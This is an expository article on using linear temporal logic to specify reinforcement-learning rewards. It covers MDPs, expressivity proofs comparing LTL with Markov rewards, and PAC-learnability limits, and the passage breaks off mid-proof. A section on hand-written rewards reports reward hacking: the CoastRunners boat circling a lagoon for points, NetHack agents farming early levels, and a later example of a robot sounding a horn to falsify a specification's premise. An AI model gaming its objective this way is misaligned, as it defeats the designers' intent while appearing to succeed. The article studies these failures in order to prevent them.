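# Temporal logic as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning: the limits of true-or-false formulas and the quantitative alternatives

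## Rewards, runs and temporal formulas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and somebody has to decide what earns it. A designer can write the task as a formula in temporal logic and have an algorithm derive the reward from it, instead of choosing the numbers by hand. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about what happens over time, such as "the robot eventually reaches the goal" or "the robot never enters the hazard". Computer scientists have used it since the late 1970s to state what programs should do.

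Linear temporal logic (LTL), the most widely used of these languages, classifies behaviour only as right or wrong. A robot that passes a hazard with ten centimetres to spare satisfies the same formula as one that keeps two metres away, and a robot that stops just short of its goal fails as completely as one that never sets out. This is a handicap because learning depends on differences in reward, and researchers have developed quantitative logics that give each course of events a number instead of a true-or-false value.

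### Environments, policies and returns

The standard model of the agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, an initial state, and a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and the actions might be moves in four directions, with uncertain outcomes because its wheels can slip.

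A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The simplest kind maps each state to a probability distribution over actions, while a more general policy can also depend on earlier states and actions. An agent that follows a policy produces a run, or trace, which is the sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that it passes through. Because transitions are random, one policy can produce many different runs, and the policy and the MDP together determine the probability of each.

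The agent does not know the transition probabilities in advance. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), describes the usual set-up. The agent has access to a simulator, or to the physical system itself, and can either reset the system to an initial state or carry out an action and observe the next state. It learns about its environment only by repeating these two operations.

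Traditionally a reward function describes the task. A Markov reward depends only on the latest transition, that is, on the state, the action and perhaps the state that follows. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Discounting keeps an endless sum finite and makes early rewards worth more than late ones. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return at step 3 but only 0.13 at step 40. The learning problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the runs the policy might produce.

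Q-learning, a standard algorithm, shows how individual rewards steer the process. It maintains an estimate q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it corrects the estimate:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, and α is a learning rate. Alechina and Logan point out in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic* that, with a table of estimates for a finite MDP, the method converges to an optimal policy if it has enough time. How much time it needs depends heavily on the rewards. If the estimates start at zero and nearly every reward is zero, the bracket stays at zero until the agent happens to receive a nonzero reward, and until then the agent learns nothing about which actions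 are good.

### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

A hand-written reward function has to both specify the task and guide the agent towards learning it. Researchers call this guidance reward shaping. Jothimurugan and colleagues regard the mixing of the two roles as the basic difficulty. Someone training a robot to carry boxes must decide when to give rewards, how large the penalty for a collision should be relative to the reward for a delivery, and how often to give the robot feedback along the way. A change made to speed up learning can also change which behaviour is best.

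In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2017), Li, Vasile and Belta trained a simulated three-jointed arm to reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles. One of their hand-written rewards gave 5 points within 0.2 units of the goal, took away 2 points inside an obstacle, and gave nothing elsewhere. Another varied smoothly and was equal to −c₁ times the distance to the goal, plus c₂ times the summed distances to the obstacles. Nothing in the task determines c₁ and c₂, so the researchers searched a grid of values and reported the best outcome. If c₂ is large enough, the arm earns more reward by moving away from the obstacles than by reaching the goal.

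An agent can sometimes collect a sensible-looking reward without doing the intended job, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress, and OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Their agent instead found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled the lagoon, timing its turns to hit the targets as they came back, while catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way along the track. Without needing to finish the race, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

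Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases, that nobody can judge a reward function apart from the environment. Points for targets along a route are a fair proxy for following it, as long as the targets do not reappear. On a track without that lagoon, the boat would probably have learned to race under the same scoring rule.

Rewarding only the real objective would remedy this, but it often makes the task too hard to learn. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a dungeon game in which winning is easy to detect but so rare that a reward for winning alone provides no usable signal. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards the end of the game. Alechina and Logan describe the same trade-off for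 terminal rewards, which an agent receives only on completing the task. Such rewards remove the incentive to collect points along the way, but learning from them typically takes a very large number of trials, and the agent may fail to learn the task at all.

Temporal logic directly addresses only the problem of specifying the task. A formula states the task separately from any scheme for guiding the learner, so a designer can say what the robot should do without weighing collisions against deliveries. But a true-or-false result at the end of a run is still a terminal reward, and it gives the learner just as little guidance as other terminal rewards.

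### Linear temporal logic

Temporal logic began in philosophy in the 1950s, when Arthur Prior, who was interested in free will and foreknowledge, extended propositional logic with operators for "sometime in the future" and "sometime in the past". *From Church and Prior to PSL* (Vardi, 2008) traces the history from Prior's work to the verification of computer chips. Pnueli brought temporal logic to computing in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Earlier work on program correctness had mostly dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop. An operating system should never stop, so its correctness depends on how it behaves while running, such as whether it answers every request. Pnueli reduced such requirements to two notions, invariance (a property holds throughout) and eventuality (whenever one situation arises, another will follow), and expressed them with two operators, G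 and F.

Present-day LTL has two more operators, X ("next") and U ("until"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*, Prior had already mentioned "next", and "until" goes back to Hans Kamp's 1968 doctoral thesis. Pnueli also said that the 1977 paper would not cover "quantitative" relations between events, such as whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds, and LTL inherited that restriction.

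Formulas are built from atoms, which are basic facts such as *goal* or *hazard*. A labelling function L maps each state of the MDP to the set of atoms true in that state, and so turns a run's sequence of states into a sequence of labels. The truth of a formula depends only on these labels. If the only atoms are *goal* and *hazard*, the distance between the robot and the hazard does not affect the truth of any formula, because L discards it.

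Larger formulas combine atoms with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then) and the four temporal operators. Each formula is true or false at each position of an infinite run w, and "w, i ⊨ φ" means that φ is true at position i of w.

| Formula | Plain reading | Condition for w, i ⊨ the formula |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next, φ | w, i+1 ⊨ φ |
| F φ | eventually φ | w, j ⊨ φ for some j ≥ i |
| G φ | always φ | w, j ⊨ φ for every j ≥ i |
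| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | w, j ⊨ ψ for some j ≥ i, and w, k ⊨ φ for every k with i ≤ k < j |

An atom is true at position i if it belongs to the label there, and ¬, ∧, ∨ and → have their ordinary meanings. A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. The present counts as part of the future, so a robot that starts at its goal satisfies F *goal* immediately. The formula φ U ψ requires ψ to hold eventually, even if φ holds forever. F and G can be defined from the other operators, since F φ abbreviates *true* U φ and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ, which says that φ is never false.

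Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) show in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that three standard reinforcement learning exercises can be written as very short formulas. In Cart-Pole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole on it, and the task is G *up*, meaning the pole always stays up. In Mountain-Car, a car has to get up a hill, so the task is F *goal*. In Pendulum, the agent must swing a pendulum upright and keep it there, so the task is F G *up*, meaning that from some moment on, the pendulum is always up. The order of the operators matters because G F *up* means only that at every moment an upright position still lies ahead. A pendulum that repeatedly swings through the top and falls satisfies G F *up* but not F G *up*.

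Nested operators also express the kind of rule that CoastRunners lacked. Alechina and Logan discuss a simplified boat race on a grid, with four arrow tiles around a circular course and a reward of 3 for entering a tile in the direction of its arrow. An agent trained on that reward shuttles back and forth over a single tile. Their formula for proper racing has four clauses, one for each tile, and the clause for the tile marked *up* is

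G(*up* → X(¬*up* U *right*))

Whenever the boat is on the *up* tile, it must stay off that tile from the next step until it has reached the *right* tile. Shuttling violates this immediately. But all four clauses are conditional, so a boat that stays in harbour and never touches an arrow tile satisfies all of them. Adding the requirement F *up* fixes this, because the boat must then reach the *up* tile, after which the four clauses require it to keep going round the course forever.

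### The number that belongs to a policy

An LTL formula φ assigns each run w the value 1 if the labels of w satisfy φ and 0 otherwise. A policy in a random environment can produce many different runs, so the natural measure of the policy is its satisfaction probability, the probability that its run satisfies φ. The LTL objective is to find a policy that maximizes this probability. Because each run's value is either 0 or 1, the satisfaction probability is also the expected value of a run.

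Jothimurugan and colleagues illustrate the measure with a small MDP in which the task is to eventually reach a target state. One policy, here called Gamble, starts with an action that leads to the target with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a dead end. The other, Wait, moves to an intermediate state from which the system passes to the target with a small probability ε at every step. Gamble has two possible runs, one with verdict 1 and one with verdict 0, so its satisfaction probability is 0.5. Wait may take a very long time, but the chance of remaining in the intermediate state for k steps is (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k grows, so its satisfaction probability is 1. Wait is therefore the best possible policy for the LTL objective, however small ε is.

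A discounted reward can reverse this ranking. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the target state, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. The expected return is then 4.5 for Gamble and about 0.74 for Wait, because Wait tends to reach the target late, when rewards are heavily discounted. Both rankings are valid, and they differ because discounting penalizes delay, which LTL's "eventually" ignores.

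For a discounted Markov reward, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, but Yang and colleagues note that the optimal policy for an LTL objective in general depends on the history. A robot that has to visit a place *t* and then return to its starting point, F(*t* ∧ F *start*), may pass through the same corridor in both directions. Its position in the corridor doesn't show whether it has already visited *t*, so it can't choose the right direction from position alone. An automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks progress through the formula, can supply the missing memory.

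### Four runs of a warehouse robot

Suppose that a warehouse robot must reach a goal region and keep out of a hazard zone. As a formula the task is

G ¬*hazard* ∧ F *goal*

which is the form that Jothimurugan and colleagues use for their own warehouse robot, with obstacles in the place of the hazard. Consider four runs. LTL needs infinite runs, so assume that each robot, once it has done what the table describes, stays put forever. Without some such assumption nobody could score run C, because a robot that is one metre short of the goal at step 100 might still arrive at step 101.

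| Run | Arrival at the goal | Closest approach to the hazard | Best position relative to the goal region | G ¬*hazard* | F *goal* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | step 3 | 2.0 m outside | 0.5 m inside | true | true | 1 |
| B | step 40 | 0.1 m outside | 0.5 m inside | true | true | 1 |
| C | never | 1.5 m outside | 1 m short | true | false | 0 |
| D | never | 0.3 m inside, at step 2 | 4 m short | false | false | 0 |

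Most people would rank these runs A, B, C, D, or might put the safer C above B if the hazard is dangerous enough. The formula gives A and B a score of 1, and C and D a score of 0. These scores do not reflect that B takes more than ten times as long as A and comes within a hand's breadth of the hazard. Nor do they reflect that C meets the safety requirement with room to spare and misses the goal by a metre, while D meets neither requirement.

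The satisfaction probability does not restore the lost distinctions, even though it can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose a policy called Fast produces run A with probability 0.9 and run D with probability 0.1, while a policy called Slow produces run B with probability 0.9 and run C with probability 0.1. Each has a satisfaction probability of 0.9, so the LTL objective treats them as equally good, even though one in ten of Fast's runs ends up inside the hazard zone and none of Slow's do.

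## What a true-or-false formula cannot express

Fast and Slow tie because the LTL objective depends only on how many runs succeed. Designers can recover some of the lost distinctions between runs with a longer formula. Others need a different logic, and at least one is lost even when every run receives a number instead of true or false.

### Degrees, delays and totals

Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2016), in *Formally Reasoning About Quality*, start from the requirement that a system eventually answers every request:

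G(*request* → F(*grant* ∨ *deny*))

A server satisfies this formula if it immediately grants each request, refuses every request after an hour, or never receives a request.

A true-or-false formula also does not distinguish degrees of failure. In ordinary LTL, G ¬*hazard* has the value 0 both for a robot that enters the hazard zone once and for one that stays there forever. Once the robot has entered, the formula gives it no incentive to leave. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, use five truth values to rank such violations by how often they occur.

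A designer who cares about delay, which "eventually" ignores, can write in a deadline, and "the goal within two steps" becomes

*goal* ∨ X(*goal* ∨ X *goal*)

A deadline of ten steps requires ten nested X operators. The resulting formula distinguishes arrival at step 10 from arrival at step 11, but not arrival at step 3 from arrival at step 10, or arrival at step 11 from never arriving. Separate formulas for several deadlines distinguish more periods, but as Almagor and colleagues point out, repeated use of X can only divide the future into finitely many zones, and the last zone has no end. With deadlines at steps 5, 10 and 20, a robot that arrives at step 40 does no better than one that arrives at step 4,000.

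Costs that add up cause similar trouble. Suppose that crossing a wet patch of floor wears out the robot's wheels. LTL can cap the number of crossings, and "at most two" is

¬F(*wet* ∧ X F(*wet* ∧ X F *wet*))

A cap of 200 needs 201 nested copies of *wet*, and the formula is equally true for any number of crossings up to the cap. A reward of −1 per crossing makes fewer crossings score higher. Some requirements on totals have no fixed cap, for example that the robot must never have made more deliveries than pick-ups. No finite automaton can check this, because the difference between the two totals can grow without limit and tracking it requires an unbounded counter.

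### Every second step

LTL has a further gap that no longer formula can close. Suppose the robot must check its battery at every even-numbered step and may do as it likes at the odd ones. With p for "checks the battery", the requirement is that p holds at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved that no LTL formula expresses this. A tempting candidate is

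p ∧ G(p → X ¬p) ∧ G(¬p → X p)

but it forces p to alternate strictly, so it rejects a robot that checks its battery at every step, which the requirement allows.

The proof uses runs wᵢ in which p is true everywhere except at position i. The run wᵢ meets the requirement exactly when i is odd. Wolper showed that a formula containing n X operators has the same truth value on every wᵢ with i > n. Such a formula therefore cannot distinguish wₙ₊₁ from wₙ₊₂, although only one of them meets the requirement.

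Wolper's argument is an induction on how the formula is built:

- An atom depends only on position 0, where p is true in all these runs. The Boolean connectives preserve agreement between runs.
- The formula X f has the same value on wᵢ as f has on wᵢ₋₁. Since f contains only n − 1 X operators and i − 1 > n − 1, the induction hypothesis applies to it.
- The formula G f holds for wᵢ exactly when f holds for each of wᵢ, wᵢ₋₁, …, wₙ₊₁ and G f holds for wₙ. By hypothesis f has a single value on all the runs from wᵢ down to wₙ₊₁, so the result does not depend on i. The same unrolling works for U.

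An automaton with two states can recognise the property that p holds at every even step. It switches between "even" and "odd" at every step and rejects the run if p is false while it is in "even". Wolper extended LTL with operators defined by grammars, which cover this property and many like it. *A Short Note on Infinite Union/Intersection of Omega Regular Languages* (Liu, 2016) lists several extensions that are as expressive as automata on infinite runs. In practice, a designer can often avoid the problem by adding a clock to the environment. If the labelling function makes an atom *even* true at every second step, the formula G(*even* → p) expresses the property.

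### Probability thresholds

A warehouse manager might want a robot to reach its goal with a probability of at least one half, and not care how far the probability exceeds that. An LTL formula can't express this requirement, because it is true or false of a single run, and a single run contains no probabilities. Maximizing the satisfaction probability doesn't capture it either, because that always ranks 0.9 above 0.6, while the manager is equally satisfied with both.

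Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that giving each run a number instead of a verdict would not help. In their example the agent makes one choice, which leads to either a good run or a bad run. Let the scores of these runs be u(good) and u(bad). The manager prefers the good run for certain to the bad run for certain, so

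u(good) > u(bad)

The manager is also indifferent between the good run for certain and an even chance of each, so

u(good) = ½ u(good) + ½ u(bad)

and therefore u(good) = u(bad), which contradicts the first line.

Averaging over runs causes this problem, so the problem remains for every quantitative logic whose expected value the agent maximizes. A designer can still impose the threshold as a separate constraint on the optimization, or use a probabilistic temporal logic, whose formulas refer to the probabilities of an environment.

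### When an assumption fails

Designers often write a specification as an implication φ → ψ, in which φ is an assumption about the environment and ψ is what the system guarantees in return. In LTL this means the same as ¬φ ∨ ψ. Suppose the warehouse formula is

G *clear* → G ¬*hazard*

meaning that if the aisle always stays clear of people, the robot never enters the hazard. If a worker steps into the aisle for one moment at step 7, the formula is true of the whole run, whatever the robot does before or afterwards. Tabuada and Neider consider this plainly inadequate, since nobody knows the real environment completely at design time and assumptions about it will inevitably fail. They want a small violation of the assumption to cause at most a small violation of the guarantee.

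A learning agent may also learn to make the implication's premise false. If the robot has a horn that brings workers into the aisle, sounding it once satisfies the formula, and a policy that does so is optimal. Writing the implication step by step, as G(*clear* → ¬*hazard*), reduces this problem because the formula then allows hazards only while somebody is in the aisle.

### Comparing formalisms by their rankings

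These examples show what LTL cannot express, but not whether ordinary rewards do better. Subramani and colleagues compared the expressive power of 17 ways of specifying an objective, including LTL, discounted Markov rewards and reward machines. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that emits rewards as it reads the run, so its rewards can depend on what happened earlier. For all 289 ordered pairs of formalisms, including each formalism paired with itself, they determined whether the first can express every objective that the second can.

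The formalisms are compared by the rankings of policies they can produce. In a given environment, an LTL formula ranks policies by satisfaction probability, and a reward function ranks them by expected return. Formalism X is at least as expressive as formalism Y if, in every finite environment, X can produce every ranking that Y can. The policies are stationary, meaning that the agent's choice depends only on the current state, although it may be random. The atoms of the LTL formulas are the transitions, so any weakness found in LTL comes from the logic and not from a labelling function that discards information.

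Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that an objective has to rank imperfect policies correctly as well as make the right policy optimal, because learning algorithms rarely find the optimum in complex environments. They note that the second requirement is almost trivial, since some Markov reward makes any given deterministic stationary policy optimal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the example of a small grid with a goal and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but it does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start.

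### Three policies and two values

LTL fails this comparison even in an environment with a single state and three actions, A, B and C, each of which leads back to that state. The designer wants to rank "always A" above "always B", and "always B" above "always C". For example, a robot might choose between loading a fast conveyor belt, a slow one and a broken one.

Subramani and colleagues prove that no LTL formula produces this ranking. The environment and the three policies are deterministic, so each policy yields exactly one run. A formula φ is either true or false of that run, so each policy satisfies φ with probability 1 or 0. For "always A" to rank strictly above "always B", the probability for "always B" must be 0. For "always B" to rank strictly above "always C", that same probability must be 1, so no formula can meet both conditions.

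The argument works for any deterministic environment and any number of deterministic policies. One formula can only sort them into two groups.

A Markov reward handles this case. If A earns 1 per step, B earns 0 and C earns −1, the returns with γ = 0.9 are 10, 0 and −10.

### What LTL ranks and discounted rewards cannot

The opposite result needs two states, *home* and *away*. At *home* the agent can stay or leave, and once *away* it can never return. Let π(α) be the policy that leaves with probability α at each step. The designer wants π(0), which never leaves, to rank above all the others, and wants the others to tie, so even a tiny chance of leaving counts as no better than leaving at once.

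The LTL formula G ¬*away* produces exactly this ranking. Under π(0) it is certainly true, so its value is 1. For any α greater than zero, however small, the agent eventually leaves with probability 1, just as the policy Wait eventually reached its target, so the value is 0.

Limit-average reward, which scores a run by its long-run average reward per step, has the same jump. If each step at *home* earns 1 and each step *away* earns 0, π(0) averages 1. Every other policy spends finitely many steps at *home* and infinitely many *away*, so it averages 0.

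A discounted reward of 1 for each step at *home* gives π(α) the value 1/(1 − γ(1 − α)). With γ = 0.9 the values change smoothly:

| Chance of leaving per step | LTL, G ¬*away* | Limit-average reward | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 9.91 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 9.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Subramani and colleagues prove that no other choice of discounted rewards can introduce the jump. If no reward is larger than c in size, then because of discounting, everything after step T contributes at most cγᵀ/(1 − γ) to the return, which is negligible when T is large. For any fixed T, the chance that π(α) leaves within the first T steps is at most αT, which is negligible when α is small. The value of π(α) must therefore approach the value of π(0) as α approaches zero. If all the policies with α > 0 have the same value, π(0) must have that value too, so the rewards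 cannot express the designer's strict preference.

The same reasoning applies to reward machines. Their rewards may depend on history, but a finite machine in a finite environment still has a largest reward, so discounting limits how much later rewards can add to the total.

Whether the jump is desirable depends on the task. It gives "never" its literal meaning, which no discounted reward can do in this environment. It also means that a robot with a one-in-a-million chance of an accident per step scores the same as one that drives straight into the hazard. An engineer choosing between real robots would usually prefer the discounted ranking.

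Limit-average reward cannot distinguish between two routes that differ only in the first few steps and then end in the same loop, because their long-run averages are equal whatever the rewards. LTL can express a preference for one of them with the formula F *upper*, where *upper* marks that route, and a Markov reward can do so by rewarding a single step on it.

### The limits of Markov reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning often assume the reward hypothesis, which in Richard Sutton's formulation holds that maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward can represent everything people mean by goals and purposes. Abel and colleagues tested this idea for Markov rewards and three notions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs of fixed length. For each notion, they found tasks that no Markov reward captures. They also designed polynomial-time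 algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or correctly report that none exists.

Subramani and colleagues adapted one of these tasks to compare rewards with LTL. The environment has two states, 1 and 2. The agent starts in either with equal probability and chooses action A or B at every step, and both actions move it to the other state. The designer wants the agent to alternate its actions, so the policies "A in state 1, B in state 2" and "B in state 1, A in state 2" should tie for first place, and "always A" and "always B" should tie for last.

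R(2, A) denotes the reward for action A in state 2. The policy "A in 1, B in 2" must beat "always A", and these differ only in state 2, so R(2, B) > R(2, A). The policy "B in 1, A in 2" must beat "always B", and these also differ only in state 2, so R(2, A) > R(2, B). No reward function satisfies both conditions, because a Markov reward scores each action separately and the designer cares about the combination. Limit-average reward fails for the same reason. The LTL formula (A → X B) ∧ (B → X A) can express the task because it relates neighbouring steps, and a reward machine can express it by storing the previous action.

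The five test cases put the main formalisms side by side:

| Ranking the designer wants | Discounted Markov reward | Reward machine | Limit-average reward | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A above always B above always C | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Never leaving above any chance of leaving, all of which tie | no | no | yes | yes |
| One early detour above another with the same ending | yes | yes | no | yes |
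| Alternating two actions above repeating one | no | yes | no | yes |
| A success probability of at least one half above anything lower, and no other preference | no | no | no | no |

Markov rewards are also limited when there are several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can combine several reward functions only as a weighted sum. This excludes "safety first", where the agent minimizes collisions and considers deliveries only to break ties. Whatever weight the designer gives to collisions, a small enough increase in their probability is worth accepting for one more delivery. Moving to LTL would not solve this. Subramani and colleagues show that no method that gives each policy a single number can express some rankings of the "safety first" type.

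Attitudes to risk are another difficulty. A cautious designer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate show that Markov rewards typically cannot express this kind of caution. The same is true of the "modal" tasks they describe, which depend on what the agent could have done, such as "always be able to return to the start". LTL formulas have a related problem, because a run shows only where the agent went, not where it could have gone. The designer would have to work out in advance which states allow a return and mark them with an atom.

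Researchers dispute how much these results count against the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions on a designer's preferences under which a Markov reward exists. Subramani and colleagues report that the theorem allows the discount factor to vary between transitions, which standard reinforcement learning does not. Bowling and colleagues also examine a counterexample from Abel and colleagues in which two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches. That example is weak because a designer could reasonably be indifferent between such policies. The alternation task does not have this problem because the agent constantly visits both states.

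The probability threshold violates the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. Under this axiom, somebody who prefers a good outcome to a bad one must also prefer the good outcome for certain to a mixture of the two. A designer who accepts the axiom will not mind doing without thresholds. However, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out goals that nobody can compare or measure on a common scale. The LTL objective rules out such goals too, because satisfaction probabilities also put all policies on one scale.

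### Probabilities and extra formulas as remedies

A defender of LTL can reply that the three-policy proof depends on a world without chance. In a random environment, satisfaction probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so one formula can rank any number of policies. These probabilities can also capture the degrees of safety that a true-or-false verdict leaves out. Suppose the warehouse floor is slippery, and a robot slides into the hazard with probability 0.01 on the wide route and 0.2 on the narrow route. A run that avoids the hazard satisfies G ¬*hazard* on either route, but the probability of satisfying the formula is 0.99 on the wide route and 0.8 on the narrow one.

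This reply is sound for tasks that end. If the robot has to pass the hazard ten times, the values are about 0.90 and 0.11. If it has to keep passing forever, both values are 0, and the two routes again rank equally. Even for tasks that end, the ranking reflects only how often the robot fails, not how badly. A scratch and a wrecked robot lower the probability by the same amount if they occur equally often.

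The other remedy is to give each of several formulas a weight and add up the weights of those that are true. For the conveyor belts, the formulas "the first action is A" and "the first action is A or B" are enough. With a weight of 1 each, "always A" scores 2, "always B" scores 1 and "always C" scores 0. The same method works for deadlines. If a run earns one point for reaching the goal within 5 steps, another for reaching it within 20 steps and another for reaching it at any time, then run A from the warehouse table scores 3, run B scores 1 and run C scores 0.

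With k formulas, a run can have at most 2ᵏ different scores, so no finite list can distinguish all possible arrival times. As with a hand-written reward, the designer must also decide how many points a safe run is worth compared with a fast one, a difficulty that LTL was meant to remove. The total score is now a quantitative objective, and LTL supplies only its parts. The formulas still help, because each one has an exact meaning and the designer weighs whole requirements instead of individual steps.

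A similar remedy for Markov reward is to use several rewards and set a minimum level for each. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that this method can pick out any set of deterministic policies. In the alternation task, one reward could count the uses of A and another the uses of B, and the designer could require at least half of the maximum for each. The two alternating policies would then meet both minimums, but the two repeating policies would not.

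### Policies with memory

Subramani and colleagues confined their comparison to stationary policies because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce only those. LTL tasks often need more. Suppose a robot at a central hub can visit a room on the left or a room on the right, and each visit takes it back to the hub. Its task is to visit the rooms in turn:

F *left* ∧ G(*left* → X(¬*left* U *right*)) ∧ G(*right* → X(¬*right* U *left*))

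A stationary policy must behave the same way every time the robot is at the hub. If it always picks the same room, it fails. If it tosses a coin, then with probability 1 it eventually picks the same room twice in a row and fails. Every stationary policy therefore has the value 0, and comparing only stationary policies does not show that a policy that remembers the last room has the value 1.

The negative results for stationary policies extend to any larger set of policies that includes them. If a formalism cannot produce some ranking of the stationary policies, it cannot produce any ranking of the larger set that orders the stationary ones that way. The three-policy proof also applies directly to deterministic policies with memory, because each still yields a single run in a deterministic environment.

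Some of the positive results do not carry over to policies with memory. Among stationary policies, the expected discounted number of times a policy makes each transition determines the probabilities of all its runs, so a formalism that ranks policies by these counts can express everything a reward machine can. When policies have memory, the counts no longer determine these probabilities. In the single-state example with conveyor belts, suppose one policy tosses a coin at every step to choose between A and B, and another tosses once and repeats the result forever. Both choose A with probability one half at each step, so their expected counts are equal and every Markov reward gives them the same expected return. Yet the formula F A ∧ F B is true with probability 1 for the first policy and with probability 0 for the second.

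Newman and Plummer (2026) prove in *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* that LTL can express every positional property that a finite automaton can recognise. A property is positional if, in every game between a system and an adversarial environment, a system that can win at all can win without memory. A finite automaton can recognise "p at every even step", but LTL cannot express it, so this requirement must need memory in at least one game. LTL can also express many goals that need memory, and no fixed amount is enough for all of them. The theorem covers games but not MDPs, where chance takes the place of the adversary and a coin toss can sometimes replace memory. For example, a robot that only has to visit both rooms infinitely often, in any order, can toss a coin each time it reaches the hub and succeed with probability 1.

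## Why LTL goals cannot be learned with guarantees from finite experience

Even when an LTL formula states a task exactly, the agent still has to learn a good policy. For discounted rewards, some algorithms guarantee that the learned policy is very probably close to the best one after a number of steps that the designer can compute in advance. Yang and colleagues prove that for most LTL formulas, including one as simple as F *goal*, no algorithm can give this guarantee.

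### What a PAC guarantee promises

The guarantee is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The user chooses a tolerance ε, which is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one, and δ, the acceptable chance that training fails to produce a policy within that tolerance. If the best possible satisfaction probability is 0.9, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95 percent of training attempts must return a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.8 or more.

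The number of samples N may depend on the formula, ε, δ, and the numbers of states and actions, but it must grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the environment. It must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them. A formula is PAC-learnable if a single algorithm provides this guarantee in every finite environment and for every labelling function.

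Discounted rewards meet this standard because late events barely affect the return. The learner only has to predict a limited number of steps well, and small errors in its probability estimates cause only small errors in the return.

### Formulas that a fixed number of steps can settle

The theorem states that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some number H, the first H positions of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. For example, the two-step deadline *goal* ∨ X(*goal* ∨ X *goal*) is finitary with H = 3.

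The finitary formulas are exactly those that belong to both of two larger classes, guarantee and safety. A formula is in the guarantee class if every run that satisfies it does so after finitely many steps, whatever happens later. A formula is in the safety class if every run that violates it does so after finitely many steps.

| Formula | Class | What a finite beginning of a run can settle |
|---|---|---|
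| *goal* ∨ X *goal* | finitary | success and failure, within two positions |
| F *goal* | guarantee | success only |
| G ¬*hazard* | safety | failure only |
| F G *up* | neither guarantee nor safety | nothing |

The formulas for Cart-Pole, Mountain-Car and Pendulum cannot be learned with guarantees from finite experience. Neither can the warehouse task G ¬*hazard* ∧ F *goal*, since a robot that has reached its goal might still enter the hazard later.

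To prove that finitary formulas are learnable, Yang and colleagues turn the formula into an automaton, combine it with the environment, and give a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts. This leaves an ordinary reward problem with H steps, for which PAC algorithms already exist. However, the resulting bound on the number of samples grows with the fourth power of H, and the size of the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

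### Two environments that look the same

The proof of the theorem's impossibility half uses two small environments. Each has a starting state *g* and two states, *h* and *q*, that the agent can never leave. In the first environment, action a₁ moves the agent from *g* to *h* with probability p, and action a₂ moves it from *g* to *q* with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays at *g*. The second environment swaps the effects of the two actions. The agent's task is F *h*, and it does not know which environment it is in.

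In the first environment, always choosing a₁ reaches *h* with probability 1, however small p is, just as the policy Wait eventually reached its target. Always choosing a₂ reaches *h* with probability 0. In the second environment, these probabilities are reversed.

Until the agent sees a transition out of *g*, its experience is the same in both environments. The chance of having seen such a transition after N samples is at most

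1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If N is one million and p is one in a billion, the chance that the agent leaves *g* at least once is about 0.1 percent. In the other 99.9 percent of cases, it stays at *g* all million times and can only guess whether it would ever leave.

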